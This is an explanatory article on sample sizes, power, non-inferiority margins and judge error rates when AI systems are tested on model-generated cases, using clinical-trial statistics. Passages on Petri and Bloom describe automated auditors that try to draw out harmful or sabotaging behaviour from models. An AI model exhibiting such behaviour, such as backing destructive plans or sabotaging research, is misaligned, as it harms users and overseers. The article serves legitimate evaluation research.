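# Statistical power and error bounds when AI systems are tested on synthetic cases

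## What a test set estimates, and what changes when a model writes it

Testing an AI system is a sampling problem. Evaluators can't run a system on every input it will receive, so they run it on some, count the failures and use that count to estimate how often it would fail on the rest. Medical researchers face the same problem. In a clinical trial, they treat hundreds or thousands of patients to learn about everyone who might take the drug. In a diagnostic accuracy study, they check a test on a limited group before hospitals use it on the public. Statisticians have spent about a century working out how large such studies have to be and how far off their results can be.

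The methods from medical statistics assume that the test cases come from the population that the claim is about. AI evaluators increasingly have a language model write the cases instead. A *synthetic test case* is a test input, conversation or scenario that a model wrote, while a *real case* comes from the use that the claim is about. Only some of the medical methods remain valid for synthetic cases, and identifying which ones requires a few definitions.

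### The basic quantities

Suppose a rail company's chatbot holds 100,000 conversations about tickets in a month, and the company wants to know how often it gives a wrong answer. These conversations are the *target population*, meaning all the cases the system will meet in the use the claim covers. An evaluator reads a *sample* of 400 conversations drawn at random. If 20 contain a wrong answer, the *failure rate* in the sample is 20/400, or 5%, which is also the best single guess for the whole month.

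A different 400 cases would have given a somewhat different figure. The *standard error* measures how much such estimates vary from sample to sample. For a failure rate p measured on n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 1.1 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges evaluators to report it with every score. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

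Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% *confidence interval*, in this case 2.9% to 7.1%. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate, provided every assumption behind them holds. Any single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, so the 95% is not the chance that the true rate lies between 2.9% and 7.1%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that interpretation among 25 common misreadings.

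Often the evaluator wants a decision more than an estimate. Suppose the chatbot's long-run failure rate is 5% and the company has a new version. The evaluator will test it on 400 conversations and call it worse if 28 or more go wrong. If the new version is exactly as good as the old one, it will still reach 28 failures about 5% of the time by chance, and the evaluator will wrongly call it worse. This is a *false-positive error*. If the new version really fails 8% of the time, the count will reach 28 in about 79% of such tests. This 79% is the *power* of the test, the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. In the other 21%, the evaluator misses the decline, which is a *false-negative error*. A power figure means little without the size of the difference, because the same test would detect a rise from 5% to 6% only about 23% of the time.

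All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the evaluator read a random sample of conversations. That assumption fails when a model invents the conversations. Greenland and colleagues point out that such assumptions are easy to write down but hard to satisfy.

### What "synthetic" covers

People use the word "synthetic" for three different things, and a single test may contain any of them. A model can write the *inputs*, which are the questions, scenarios or documents that the tested system has to read. A model can also simulate the *user or the environment*, replying turn by turn as a customer would, or returning the output of a search tool that does not exist. A model can supply the *labels* by marking the tested system's output as a pass or a failure, and a model in this role is called a *judge*.

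Evaluators can freely combine real and model-generated inputs, environments and labels. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The inputs were real and only the labels came from a model. For coding agents, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a variant in which another model also stands in for the agent's tools, so the requests are real but the environment is simulated. Which parts are simulated affects what an evaluator can claim. The AI developer Anthropic tested how well its Mythos 5.1 model could run influence campaigns and classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the people it tried to influence were simulated.

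Testers often have to invent conversations because they have no real ones to replay. OpenAI could replay traffic from its earlier models, but a company about to launch its first product has none. Other cases are too rare or too dangerous to collect. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would appear in a random sample of a million only about one time in ten. It would also be wrong to wait for real overdoses or car crashes to supply test cases. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists dangerous driving scenarios and clinical records among the data that researchers now generate. Privacy also restricts the use of real conversations, especially for outsiders, since a developer may have permission to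 study its users' conversations when an independent auditor does not.

Then there is labour. Anthropic says that its automated tool lets researchers test an idea about a model's behaviour with minutes of hands-on effort.

### Petri and Bloom

That tool is Petri, released in October 2025. The idea behind it goes back to 2022, when Anthropic researchers had language models write the questions for more than a hundred tests of model behaviour. Most were short questions with fixed answer choices. In Petri, a model also conducts the conversation. A researcher supplies a "seed instruction" that describes a scenario. In one example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the "auditor" model plays someone who is entering a manic episode without realising it and wants the tested system to support their destructive plans. The auditor talks to the system over many turns, and a judge then scores the transcript.

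The first release of Petri covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. According to Anthropic, it has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it heavily when testing whether models will sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops Petri.

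Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try another line when the system declines. This helps it find failures, but it is a poor way to estimate how common they are. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that Anthropic built to make that estimate. The researcher specifies a behaviour. One model works out what the behaviour involves and writes scenarios meant to bring it out, a model then plays the user and any tools, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. A diversity setting controls how varied the scenarios are. At 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains ten distinct scenarios in five versions each.

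It is unclear what this headline figure is a percentage of, although it looks just like the rail company's 5%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally do not know how common any of these behaviours is in the models they test. They also found that the figure depends on which model plays the user. In one experiment they compared an ordinary model with a copy instructed to grow steadily more peppy as a conversation went on. With the same tested systems and judge, the two differed by about six points on the ten-point scale when most models played the user, but by only one point when GPT-5 did.

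Bloom distinguished such altered models from ordinary ones for nine of ten traits. This is decent evidence that it can rank systems, but much weaker evidence that the rates it measures match rates in use.

### From the generator's output to real use

Miller justifies the standard error by assuming that a test's questions are a random sample from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse: accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark, and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for the second are wider because they account for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

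With synthetic cases, the super-population is everything the *generator* could produce, where the generator means the model together with its prompts and filters. If cases are drawn independently from the generator, the formulas above work for the failure rate on its output. They don't measure how that output differs from what users will type.

A mismatch between the proportions of cases in a test set and those in real use can by itself badly distort an accuracy estimate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while a colleague with the opposite mix reports 86%. In Germany, which has roughly three dogs to every four cats, the classifier would score 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, and either could fix the result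 by reweighting because the proportions of cats and dogs are public knowledge, but nobody has equivalent figures for the things people ask a chatbot.

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) reports that there is no standardised benchmark for checking whether synthetic data is representative, and warns that generated data can match real data on summary statistics while following a quite different distribution. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a circular problem in which synthetic data is supposed to replace real data, but modelling a domain well requires real data about it.

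A failure rate measured on synthetic cases can be wrong in three ways. *Sampling error* arises because the test set contains only some of the cases the generator could produce. The *generator gap* is the failure rate on the target population minus the failure rate on everything the generator could produce. *Labelling error* arises when the judge misses failures or flags good answers. The judge's sensitivity is the share of failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes.

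The rail chatbot fails in 5% of real conversations. Suppose it fails in 3% of the conversations that some generator could write, so the generator gap is 2 points. Suppose also that the judge misses one failure in five and raises no false alarms. As cases are added, the measured failure rate will then settle around 2.4%.

| | 400 synthetic cases | 40,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error (one standard error) | 0.77 points | 0.08 points |
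| Labelling error | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Generator gap | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% confidence interval around 2.4% | 0.9% to 3.9% | 2.25% to 2.55% |

Using a hundred times as many cases cut the sampling error to a tenth but did not change the gap between the synthetic and real failure rates. Neither interval contains the true 5%, though the larger test looks far more precise. A generator instructed to provoke failures, as in Bloom, may well err in the other direction and produce a higher failure rate than real use does. That error is on the cautious side, but the evaluator cannot assume that the gap runs in that direction.

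*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. At one point the Facebook survey estimated national uptake no better than a simple random sample of ten people would have. The paper splits the error into three factors: the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer gets recorded, how small a share of the population responded, and how much answers vary across the population. With a quarter of a million responses from some 250 million adults, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to produce an error of 17 points.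 Random selection keeps that correlation near zero, but a larger sample doesn't unless the survey reaches nearly everybody.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) defends the survey. It accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination and that size does not guarantee accuracy, but argues that for questions such as where to send resources, each week's responses were worth as much as a random sample of thousands or tens of thousands. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's ranking of states barely agreed with the official figures in March 2021 but agreed much better in May. A biased source can therefore sometimes be useful for comparisons. This defence is arguably weaker for synthetic cases, because the Facebook respondents at least belonged to the population being studied.

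### A clean result on 3,000 conversations

Some claims cannot rest on comparisons. Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that answers the public's questions about medicines, such as whether two tablets are safe together, what to do about a missed dose, or how much paracetamol a child can have. The company expects one million conversations a month and will tolerate a harmful answer in at most 1 conversation in 1,000, which allows up to 1,000 harmful conversations a month.

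The company has no real conversations yet, so it uses a generator to write 150 scenarios and 20 variations on each, for 3,000 conversations in all. The variations change the drug, the patient's age or the tone of the question. The assistant answers each one, and a judge reads every answer and flags none as harmful.

The formula for the standard error doesn't help here. When p is zero, it gives zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the company had shown that the assistant never fails. Statisticians have a separate bound for tests with no failures, but it assumes independent, correctly labelled cases drawn from the population that the claim is about. A model labelled these 3,000 conversations, which derive from 150 ideas, and no member of the public wrote any of them. An assistant that failed at exactly the tolerated rate would have given about three harmful answers in 3,000 such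 conversations, and the judge flagged none. That result alone doesn't establish how many of next month's million conversations the company can call safe.

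## Choosing the difference to detect and the number of cases, as clinical trials do

The company behind the medicines assistant chose 3,000 conversations without working out what it could learn from that many. Planners of clinical trials first write down what the trial has to establish and decide how often they are willing to be wrong, then calculate how many patients they need. The company can follow the same steps when deciding whether to replace its assistant with a newer version.

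### The outcome and the smallest difference that matters

A trial's *primary outcome* is the measurement that decides whether the treatment worked. The FDA, the US drug regulator, advises planners in *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) to usually choose only one and to define it exactly. "Mortality" is too vague, because planners could compare either the share of patients alive on a given date or the overall distribution of survival times.

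"Accuracy" can be just as vague. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) scored one model's answers to a set of school maths problems twice, changing only the filter that picks out the final answer. Accuracy was 23.2% with one filter and 56.6% with the other. So the company has to specify the scoring rules along with the outcome. Suppose it chooses the share of conversations in which the assistant's answer is complete and correct, as labelled by a particular judge with a particular rubric.

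Planners next choose the smallest difference that matters, which they have to judge from how the system will be used rather than calculate from a formula. The FDA lets planners of clinical trials base it on the smallest effect that would change how doctors treat patients, or on the effect they expect, if that is larger. Suppose the current assistant answers 90% of conversations completely and correctly, and the company decides that switching is worth the cost only if the new version reaches 93%. At a million conversations a month, that increase means 30,000 more conversations answered completely and correctly each month.

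The planners also set the two error rates. By convention the false-positive rate is 5% or less and the false-negative rate is 10% to 20%, so the power is 80% to 90%. The FDA accepts other values if the planners justify them.

### From error rates to a number of cases

Most trials compare two groups, or *arms*. Staff allocate patients to the arms at random, which makes the arms comparable with each other but, unlike random sampling, doesn't make them representative of future patients. Suppose each arm has n cases and the true success rates are p₁ and p₂. The variances of two independent estimates add, so the standard error of the observed difference is

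√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

If the two versions are equally good, the observed difference will land more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so the evaluator puts the bar for "significant" there. If the true difference is δ, the observed differences scatter around δ, and 80% of them land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. A test with both properties needs these two points to coincide. That makes δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

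n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where a is 1.96 for 5% significance and b is 0.84 for 80% power. For 90% against 93%, this is 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 conversations per arm. The standard error is then 1.07 points and the bar sits at 2.1 points.

The inputs are partly guesses, so the FDA asks planners to show how the answer moves when the guesses are wrong. It can move a lot:

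| Comparison | Significance | Power | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% against 93% | 5% | 80% | 1,350 |
| 90% against 93% | 5% | 90% | 1,810 |
| 90% against 93% | 0.5% | 80% | 2,300 |
| 80% against 83% | 5% | 80% | 2,630 |
| 90% against 91.5% | 5% | 80% | 5,850 |

The difference to detect has the largest effect on the number of cases because the formula squares it. Halving the difference more than quadruples the number of cases in this example, whereas raising the power to 90% adds only a third.

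### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often want to claim only that a cheaper or faster new version is no less safe than the old one. An ordinary comparison that finds no significant difference is not enough to support that claim.

Suppose the company tests each version on 400 conversations and counts how often it leaves out a warning the user needed. The old version does so 20 times and the new one 28 times. The P value is 0.23, far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.3, so the result is compatible with a doubled failure rate. A developer who wanted a non-significant result could get one by running a small enough test. The FDA considers it inappropriate to conclude from a non-significant result that one treatment is as good as another.

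Trial planners instead use a *non-inferiority trial*, which reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new treatment is worse by at least some margin, m, unless the data rule that out. They compute a confidence interval for the increase in failures and check that its upper end is below m. A false positive then means approving a treatment that is worse by m or more, so limiting the false positive rate protects the public.

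Suppose the true failure rate is 5% for both versions and the company will tolerate a rise of one point at most. Only one direction matters, so a one-sided 5% test with a = 1.645 will do. The number of cases per arm is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01²,

or about 5,900. European regulators use a stricter one-sided 2.5%, which raises it to about 7,500.

Both figures assume that the two versions have the same true failure rate. If the new version fails 5.5% of the time, it is still within the margin, but only by half a point, so the test needs about 24,600 cases per arm. If it fails 4.5% of the time, slightly less than the old version, about 2,500 per arm are enough.

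A wider margin makes the trial cheaper, so regulators want a reason for it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) tells planners to relate the margin to outcomes that patients care about. If no feasible trial could exclude a difference that matters, they should admit this rather than pick a margin because it is achievable. For the assistant, one point means 10,000 more conversations a month in which someone doesn't get a needed warning, and the company would have to argue that this is acceptable. The company should also compare every new version with the same reference. If each version may be one point worse than the last, five updates could make the assistant five points worse without any of them failing its test.

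AI developers rarely state a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (one shrunk to run more cheaply) was as good as the original, and none came with a margin set in advance. The claims may well be true, but readers have no standard to check them against.

A non-inferiority trial also needs what the European Medicines Agency calls *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a difference if there is one. Sloppy measurement makes treatments look alike, which makes it harder to show that a drug works in an ordinary trial but easier for a weaker drug to pass a non-inferiority trial. Synthetic tests can have the same problem. If the generator writes easy conversations, both versions of the assistant will do well on them. If the judge misses half of all failures, a real rise of two points in the failure rate will show up as a rise of one. Drug researchers can check assay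 sensitivity by adding a placebo arm, which should do visibly worse. An evaluator could similarly include a version of the assistant with known faults, and distrust the test if that version also passes.

### Fixing the plan before seeing results

An evaluator who measures ten outcomes and then picks the most favourable has a much higher false-positive rate than the one used to calculate the number of cases. Researchers prevent this by registering the plan in a dated public record before collecting data. The FDA considers it almost always unacceptable to change the primary outcome after seeing which patients got which treatment.

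Synthetic cases give evaluators another way to cheat, perhaps without noticing it. After a disappointing result, an evaluator can adjust the generator's prompt and have new conversations within the hour. A registered plan therefore has to specify in advance the generator, its prompts and filters, and the judge, as well as the outcome measure.

*Multiple outcomes* raise the error rate even when the evaluator reports them all. With ten independent outcomes and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten outcomes needs a P value of 0.5% or less. Holm's method loses less power. It compares the smallest P value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on until one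 misses its threshold.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models (36 possible pairs) on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam-style questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without the correction, all three would have been significant, with P values below 0.03. Chandrahas had only total scores, and comparing the models question by question might have confirmed some of these gaps.

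The correction for multiple tests isn't needed when a product must pass on every outcome, because one lucky result isn't enough to pass. But this requirement lowers the overall power. Suppose the company wants to show that its new version is no worse in any of ten categories, such as children's doses or drug interactions, and each test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, an equally good version will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 12,700 cases per arm in each category, compared with 5,900 when testing only one category.

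*Interim looks* cause a similar problem. An evaluator who checks the P value after each 20% of the cases, and stops the first time it falls below 0.05, will wrongly find a difference between identical models about 14% of the time. Trial planners who want the option of stopping early use a *group sequential design*, which fixes the looks in advance and divides the allowed 5% chance of a false positive among them. With five equally spaced looks, for example, the evaluator can require a P value below about 0.016 each time.

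A test on synthetic cases may finish in an afternoon, so stopping early often saves little. Evaluators are more likely to be tempted to continue. If the first 500 cases give a P value of 0.08, an evaluator can generate 500 more and test again. Public leaderboards also have no natural end. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied a rule that keeps the error rate at 5% however often the results are checked, and found that it roughly doubled the threshold a gap must exceed.

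Most of these habits appear in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that compare people given access to an AI system with people who lack it. Under these guidelines, researchers should register the trial, name a single primary outcome, calculate power, state whether they are testing for superiority or non-inferiority, and set stopping rules beforehand. The guidelines don't cover tests of a model on its own, but the statistical reasoning is the same. Nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines improves research.

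Their most demanding rule requires a P value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early studies in a young field set precedents. Under this rule, the company would need 2,300 conversations per arm instead of 1,350. If it kept to 1,350, the test's power would fall from 80% to 50%. That loss of power is reasonable when someone claims an improvement, but not when the test is meant to catch a decline, because it would miss half of the declines of that size. Non-inferiority tests avoid this conflict, since a stricter threshold makes it harder to declare a worse model safe.

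### Running both models on the same cases

A patient in a two-arm trial usually receives one treatment, but an evaluator can give every case to both models. This *paired* design needs far fewer cases because some conversations are hard for any assistant, and comparing the models on each conversation removes this shared variation.

Let d be the share of cases on which exactly one of the two models passes. The variance of the difference on a single case is d − δ², so

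n = (a + b)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

Suppose again that the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 93%. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on 15.6% of conversations and the formula would give 1,350, as before. If they instead disagree on 7%, with only the new version right on 5% and only the old one right on 2%, about 600 conversations are enough, each answered by both versions.

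The usual test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the cases on which the models disagree. In 600 conversations, the new version should do better in about 30 and worse in about 12. The test divides the difference between these counts by the square root of their sum, which gives 18/√42, or about 2.8, matching the 2.80 standard errors in the original calculation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided form of the test to detect whether compression has damaged a model. As with any test for a difference, a negative result doesn't show that the model is undamaged.

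To show that a model is no worse, the evaluator again needs a margin. With equal failure rates, the number of cases is (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m², where d is the share of cases on which the two versions disagree and m is the margin. If the two versions of the assistant each leave out warnings in 5% of conversations and disagree on 4%, about 2,500 conversations can rule out a rise of one percentage point. The company's 3,000 conversations would be enough if they were independent, but they are not, because they were built from only 150 scenarios. If both versions give harmful answers in 1 conversation in 1,000, ruling out a doubling takes about 12,400 conversations when their failures are unrelated, and about 6,200 when they disagree on only 1 in 1,000.

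Singh used the same formula to plan comparisons of compressed models with their originals. On MMLU, a compressed model and its original typically disagree on 14% of questions, so a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions, or 7,727 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Singh presents these as the numbers needed to show equivalence, meaning that the compressed model is neither worse nor better by more than the margin. Both numbers are too low for that claim, because an equivalence test can fail on either side. With 2,164 questions the test has about 60% power, and reaching 80% takes about 3,000. For the one-sided claim that the compressed model is not worse by more than the margin, 2,164 questions are enough.

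Recording the disagreements also reveals changes that the totals don't show. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, yet one alone was right on 9.1% of the problems and the other alone on 8.5%. Similarly, a medicines assistant's failure rate could stay at 5% while its failures moved from adults' doses to children's.

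### Asking each question more than once

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Miller gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons that separates this noise from the differences between questions:

n = (a + b)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ².

A model's expected score on a question is the average it would get over endless attempts. The term ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The terms σ₁² and σ₂² are the typical variances of a single answer's score on a given question for each model, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers that the evaluator collects from each model per question.

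In Miller's example, there is no variation between attempts and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a three-point difference with 5% significance and 80% power then takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. The example has a small error. Miller assumes that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, which would make ω² 1/12 and reduce the requirement to 727 questions, whereas an ω² of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The advice still works as a rule of thumb, but ω² varies between tests, so evaluators do better to estimate it from earlier results.

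Collecting more answers per question helps when questions are scarce. Miller considers a test with 198 questions in which σ₁² and σ₂² are both 1/6. With one answer per question, the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is 13.2 points. With ten answers, it falls to 7.5. (Using 1/12 for ω², the figures would be 12.9 and 6.8.) Further answers add little, because even an unlimited number would leave Miller's figure at about 6.6 points, and the evaluator needs more questions to detect a smaller difference.

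### Benchmarks too small for the claims made on them

Language researchers long ignored these calculations. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined GLUE, then a standard collection of language tests. One of its tasks was to classify 1,821 sentences as positive or negative. The best model was already right 97.2% of the time, and a new model had to beat it by about 1.0 percentage point for the test to have 80% power to detect the improvement. The papers that claimed progress on this task reported an average gain of 0.57 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they studied had adequate power.

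A small test can miss real improvements, and it also exaggerates the effects it does find. Card and colleagues imagine a population in which 65% of people prefer dialogue system B to system A. A survey of 100 people will detect the preference more than 80% of the time, while a survey of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time. Among 25 people, a significant result in B's favour requires at least 18 votes, or 72%, so every survey of that size that detects the preference overstates B's lead. When no simple formula fits, they recommend simulation, which means assuming a true difference, generating thousands of artificial test results, and counting how many are significant.

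The benchmarks have grown since then, but so has the number of closely matched models. Kotawala took 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and asked whether the benchmark had enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. For 11 of them it didn't. The same was true of four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. These counts already allow for pairing, which typically cut the required number of questions by half or slightly more compared with an unpaired formula. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose formula is in fact paired.)

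Kotawala's standard requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors, which is stricter than the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. On one benchmark of 10,042 questions, two models were 0.46 points apart, with a P value of 0.049. That gap is barely significant, and a test designed to detect a difference of that size reliably would need about twice as many questions.

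## Measuring error rates, as diagnostic accuracy studies do

Every sample size so far depends on knowing which answers are harmful. In the company's test, a judge labels the answers, and some of its labels will be wrong. Blood tests and scans also give wrong results, and medical researchers measure how often in a *diagnostic accuracy study*. Each patient takes the test under study, and doctors also establish whether the patient has the disease by the best available method, called the *reference standard*.

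For the medicines assistant, the judge corresponds to the diagnostic test and a harmful answer corresponds to the disease. A panel of pharmacists who read each conversation can serve as the reference standard.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose the judge and the pharmacists both read 10,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a harmful answer.

| | Harmful answer | Good answer | Total |
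|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Judge passes it | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *prevalence* is the share of cases that have the condition, which here is the assistant's failure rate of 1%. The judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers, so its sensitivity is 90%, and it passes 9,405 of the 9,900 good ones, so its specificity is 95%. Someone who receives a flag also wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the *positive predictive value*, which is only 15% here, because 90 of the 585 flags are correct.

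A much larger share of the same judge's flags are correct when harmful answers are common. Given 5,000 harmful answers and 5,000 good ones, it would flag 4,500 of the harmful ones and 250 of the good ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the most the company will tolerate, it would flag about 50,850 of a month's million conversations, and only 900 of those, about 2%, would be harmful.

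The *negative predictive value*, the share of passed answers that are good, is 99.9% in the table, but a judge that passed everything would still score 99%.

These definitions show why the company's clean result is doubtful. Its judge flagged none of 3,000 synthetic conversations. A judge with 95% specificity would have flagged about 150 even if every answer had been good, so the company's judge must have a specificity close to 100% on such conversations. But its sensitivity could be anything, because a judge that never flags an answer would have produced the same result.

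Many judges give a score, and the evaluator chooses the cut-off at which an answer counts as a failure. A lower cut-off catches more harmful answers but also raises more false alarms. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) point out in *Targeted test evaluation* that a target for sensitivity alone is usually pointless, because researchers can always reach it by moving the cut-off.

### How many true failures the study needs

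Only the harmful answers provide information about sensitivity. When they are rare, the pharmacists have to read a great many conversations to find enough of them. Buderer (1996), in *Statistical Methodology*, built this into a sample-size formula. To estimate a sensitivity S to within L either way, researchers need

n = z² × S(1 − S) / (L² × P)

people, where P is the prevalence and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula for specificity has the same form, with 1 − P in place of P. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, advise researchers who care equally about both to calculate both numbers and take the larger.

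Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five points requires 139 harmful answers (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, the part of the formula without P, rounded up). At 1% prevalence, the pharmacists have to read about 13,900 conversations to find that many, which takes nearly 700 hours at three minutes each. At 1 in 1,000, they have to read 139,000. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within five points requires only 74 conversations.

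Buderer's formula is an approximation, and here it underestimates the sample needed. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, used exact intervals and found that the same precision at 40% prevalence requires 395 people, including 158 true cases. Buderer's formula gives 139 true cases.

An evaluator who wants to show that sensitivity exceeds some minimum needs a power calculation instead. Shiota, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the standard version:

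n = (a√[θ₀(1 − θ₀)] + b√[θ₁(1 − θ₁)])² / (P(θ₁ − θ₀)²),

where θ₀ is the minimum, θ₁ is the sensitivity the researchers expect, and a and b set the significance level and the power as before. To show that a test with 90% sensitivity beats a minimum of 80%, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, they need 83 true cases. That is 415 people at 20% prevalence, or about 8,300 at 1%.

Planning around an average prevalence can leave some conditions with no cases at all. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a test for 22 respiratory infections that uses one swab. The researchers assumed an average prevalence of 10% per infection, for which Buderer's formula gives a sample of 1,383 people, and enrolled 1,501. Three of the infections, including whooping cough, had no cases, and seven others had between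 1 and 18. Similarly, a company that plans its test of an AI system around an overall failure rate of 1% could find many missed drug interactions but no wrong doses for children.

### Minimums for both error rates

To decide whether a test is good enough, researchers set a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity before they start. The test succeeds only if the lower ends of both confidence intervals exceed their minimums. Because both must do so, the researchers don't have to correct for multiple comparisons.

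The minimum acceptable sensitivity and specificity depend on the consequences of each kind of error. In *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, Domingo, Satyagraha and colleagues (2013) discuss a test for an enzyme deficiency that makes some malaria drugs dangerous. They want a sensitivity above 95% but would accept a specificity just over 70%, because a false alarm only keeps the drug from someone who could have taken it.

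Korevaar and colleagues give an example in which 35 of 100 children with a sore throat have a strep infection, and doctors want a rule for choosing which children to treat. Researchers decided that the rule should catch at least 85% of the infections, which means about 30 antibiotic prescriptions, and lead to no more than 40 prescriptions in all. That leaves ten for the 65 children without strep, so the specificity also has to be at least 85%. If the rule's true sensitivity is 92% and its true specificity is 95%, the study needs 179 children with strep and 76 without to have 90% power to show that each measure meets its 85% minimum. Finding 179 infected children means recruiting about 511. More than 330 of them won't have strep, so the study is almost certain to show that the specificity is high enough, and the chance of showing that both measures are stays near 90%.

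The company can derive a minimum specificity from its staffing in the same way. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of a million monthly conversations, the judge catches 90% of those failures, and the pharmacists can review 20,000 flags a month. After the 9,000 correct flags, the pharmacists can review 11,000 false alarms from the other 990,000 conversations. The judge therefore needs a specificity of about 98.9%. The 95% in the table would produce far more flags than the pharmacists could review.

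A perfect score on a few cases doesn't show that a test meets a required minimum. The swab test detected all 13 cases of one influenza strain, but Tai and colleagues did not count this as a pass because the lower end of the confidence interval was 77%, below the required 80%. Such care with small samples is uncommon. Korevaar and colleagues found that no more than 11% of 126 published diagnostic accuracy studies justified their sample size.

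### Why researchers recruit consecutive patients

According to NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a planning tool from an Indian veterinary institute, Buderer's formula assumes that the people in the study are independent and representative of those who will take the test. It also assumes that everyone gets the reference standard, whatever their test result, and that the reference standard is always correct.

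Researchers get a representative sample by recruiting consecutive patients whom doctors suspect of having the disease, before anyone knows who has it. The sample then includes mild and severe cases, as well as people who have similar symptoms but not the disease. If the disease is rare, the sample contains few cases. *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations* (Holtman, Berger and colleagues) gives the example of inflammatory bowel disease, which affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic stomach complaints. A study of 6,146 such children would include only 61 with the disease, and if the test caught 49 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 70% to 90%.

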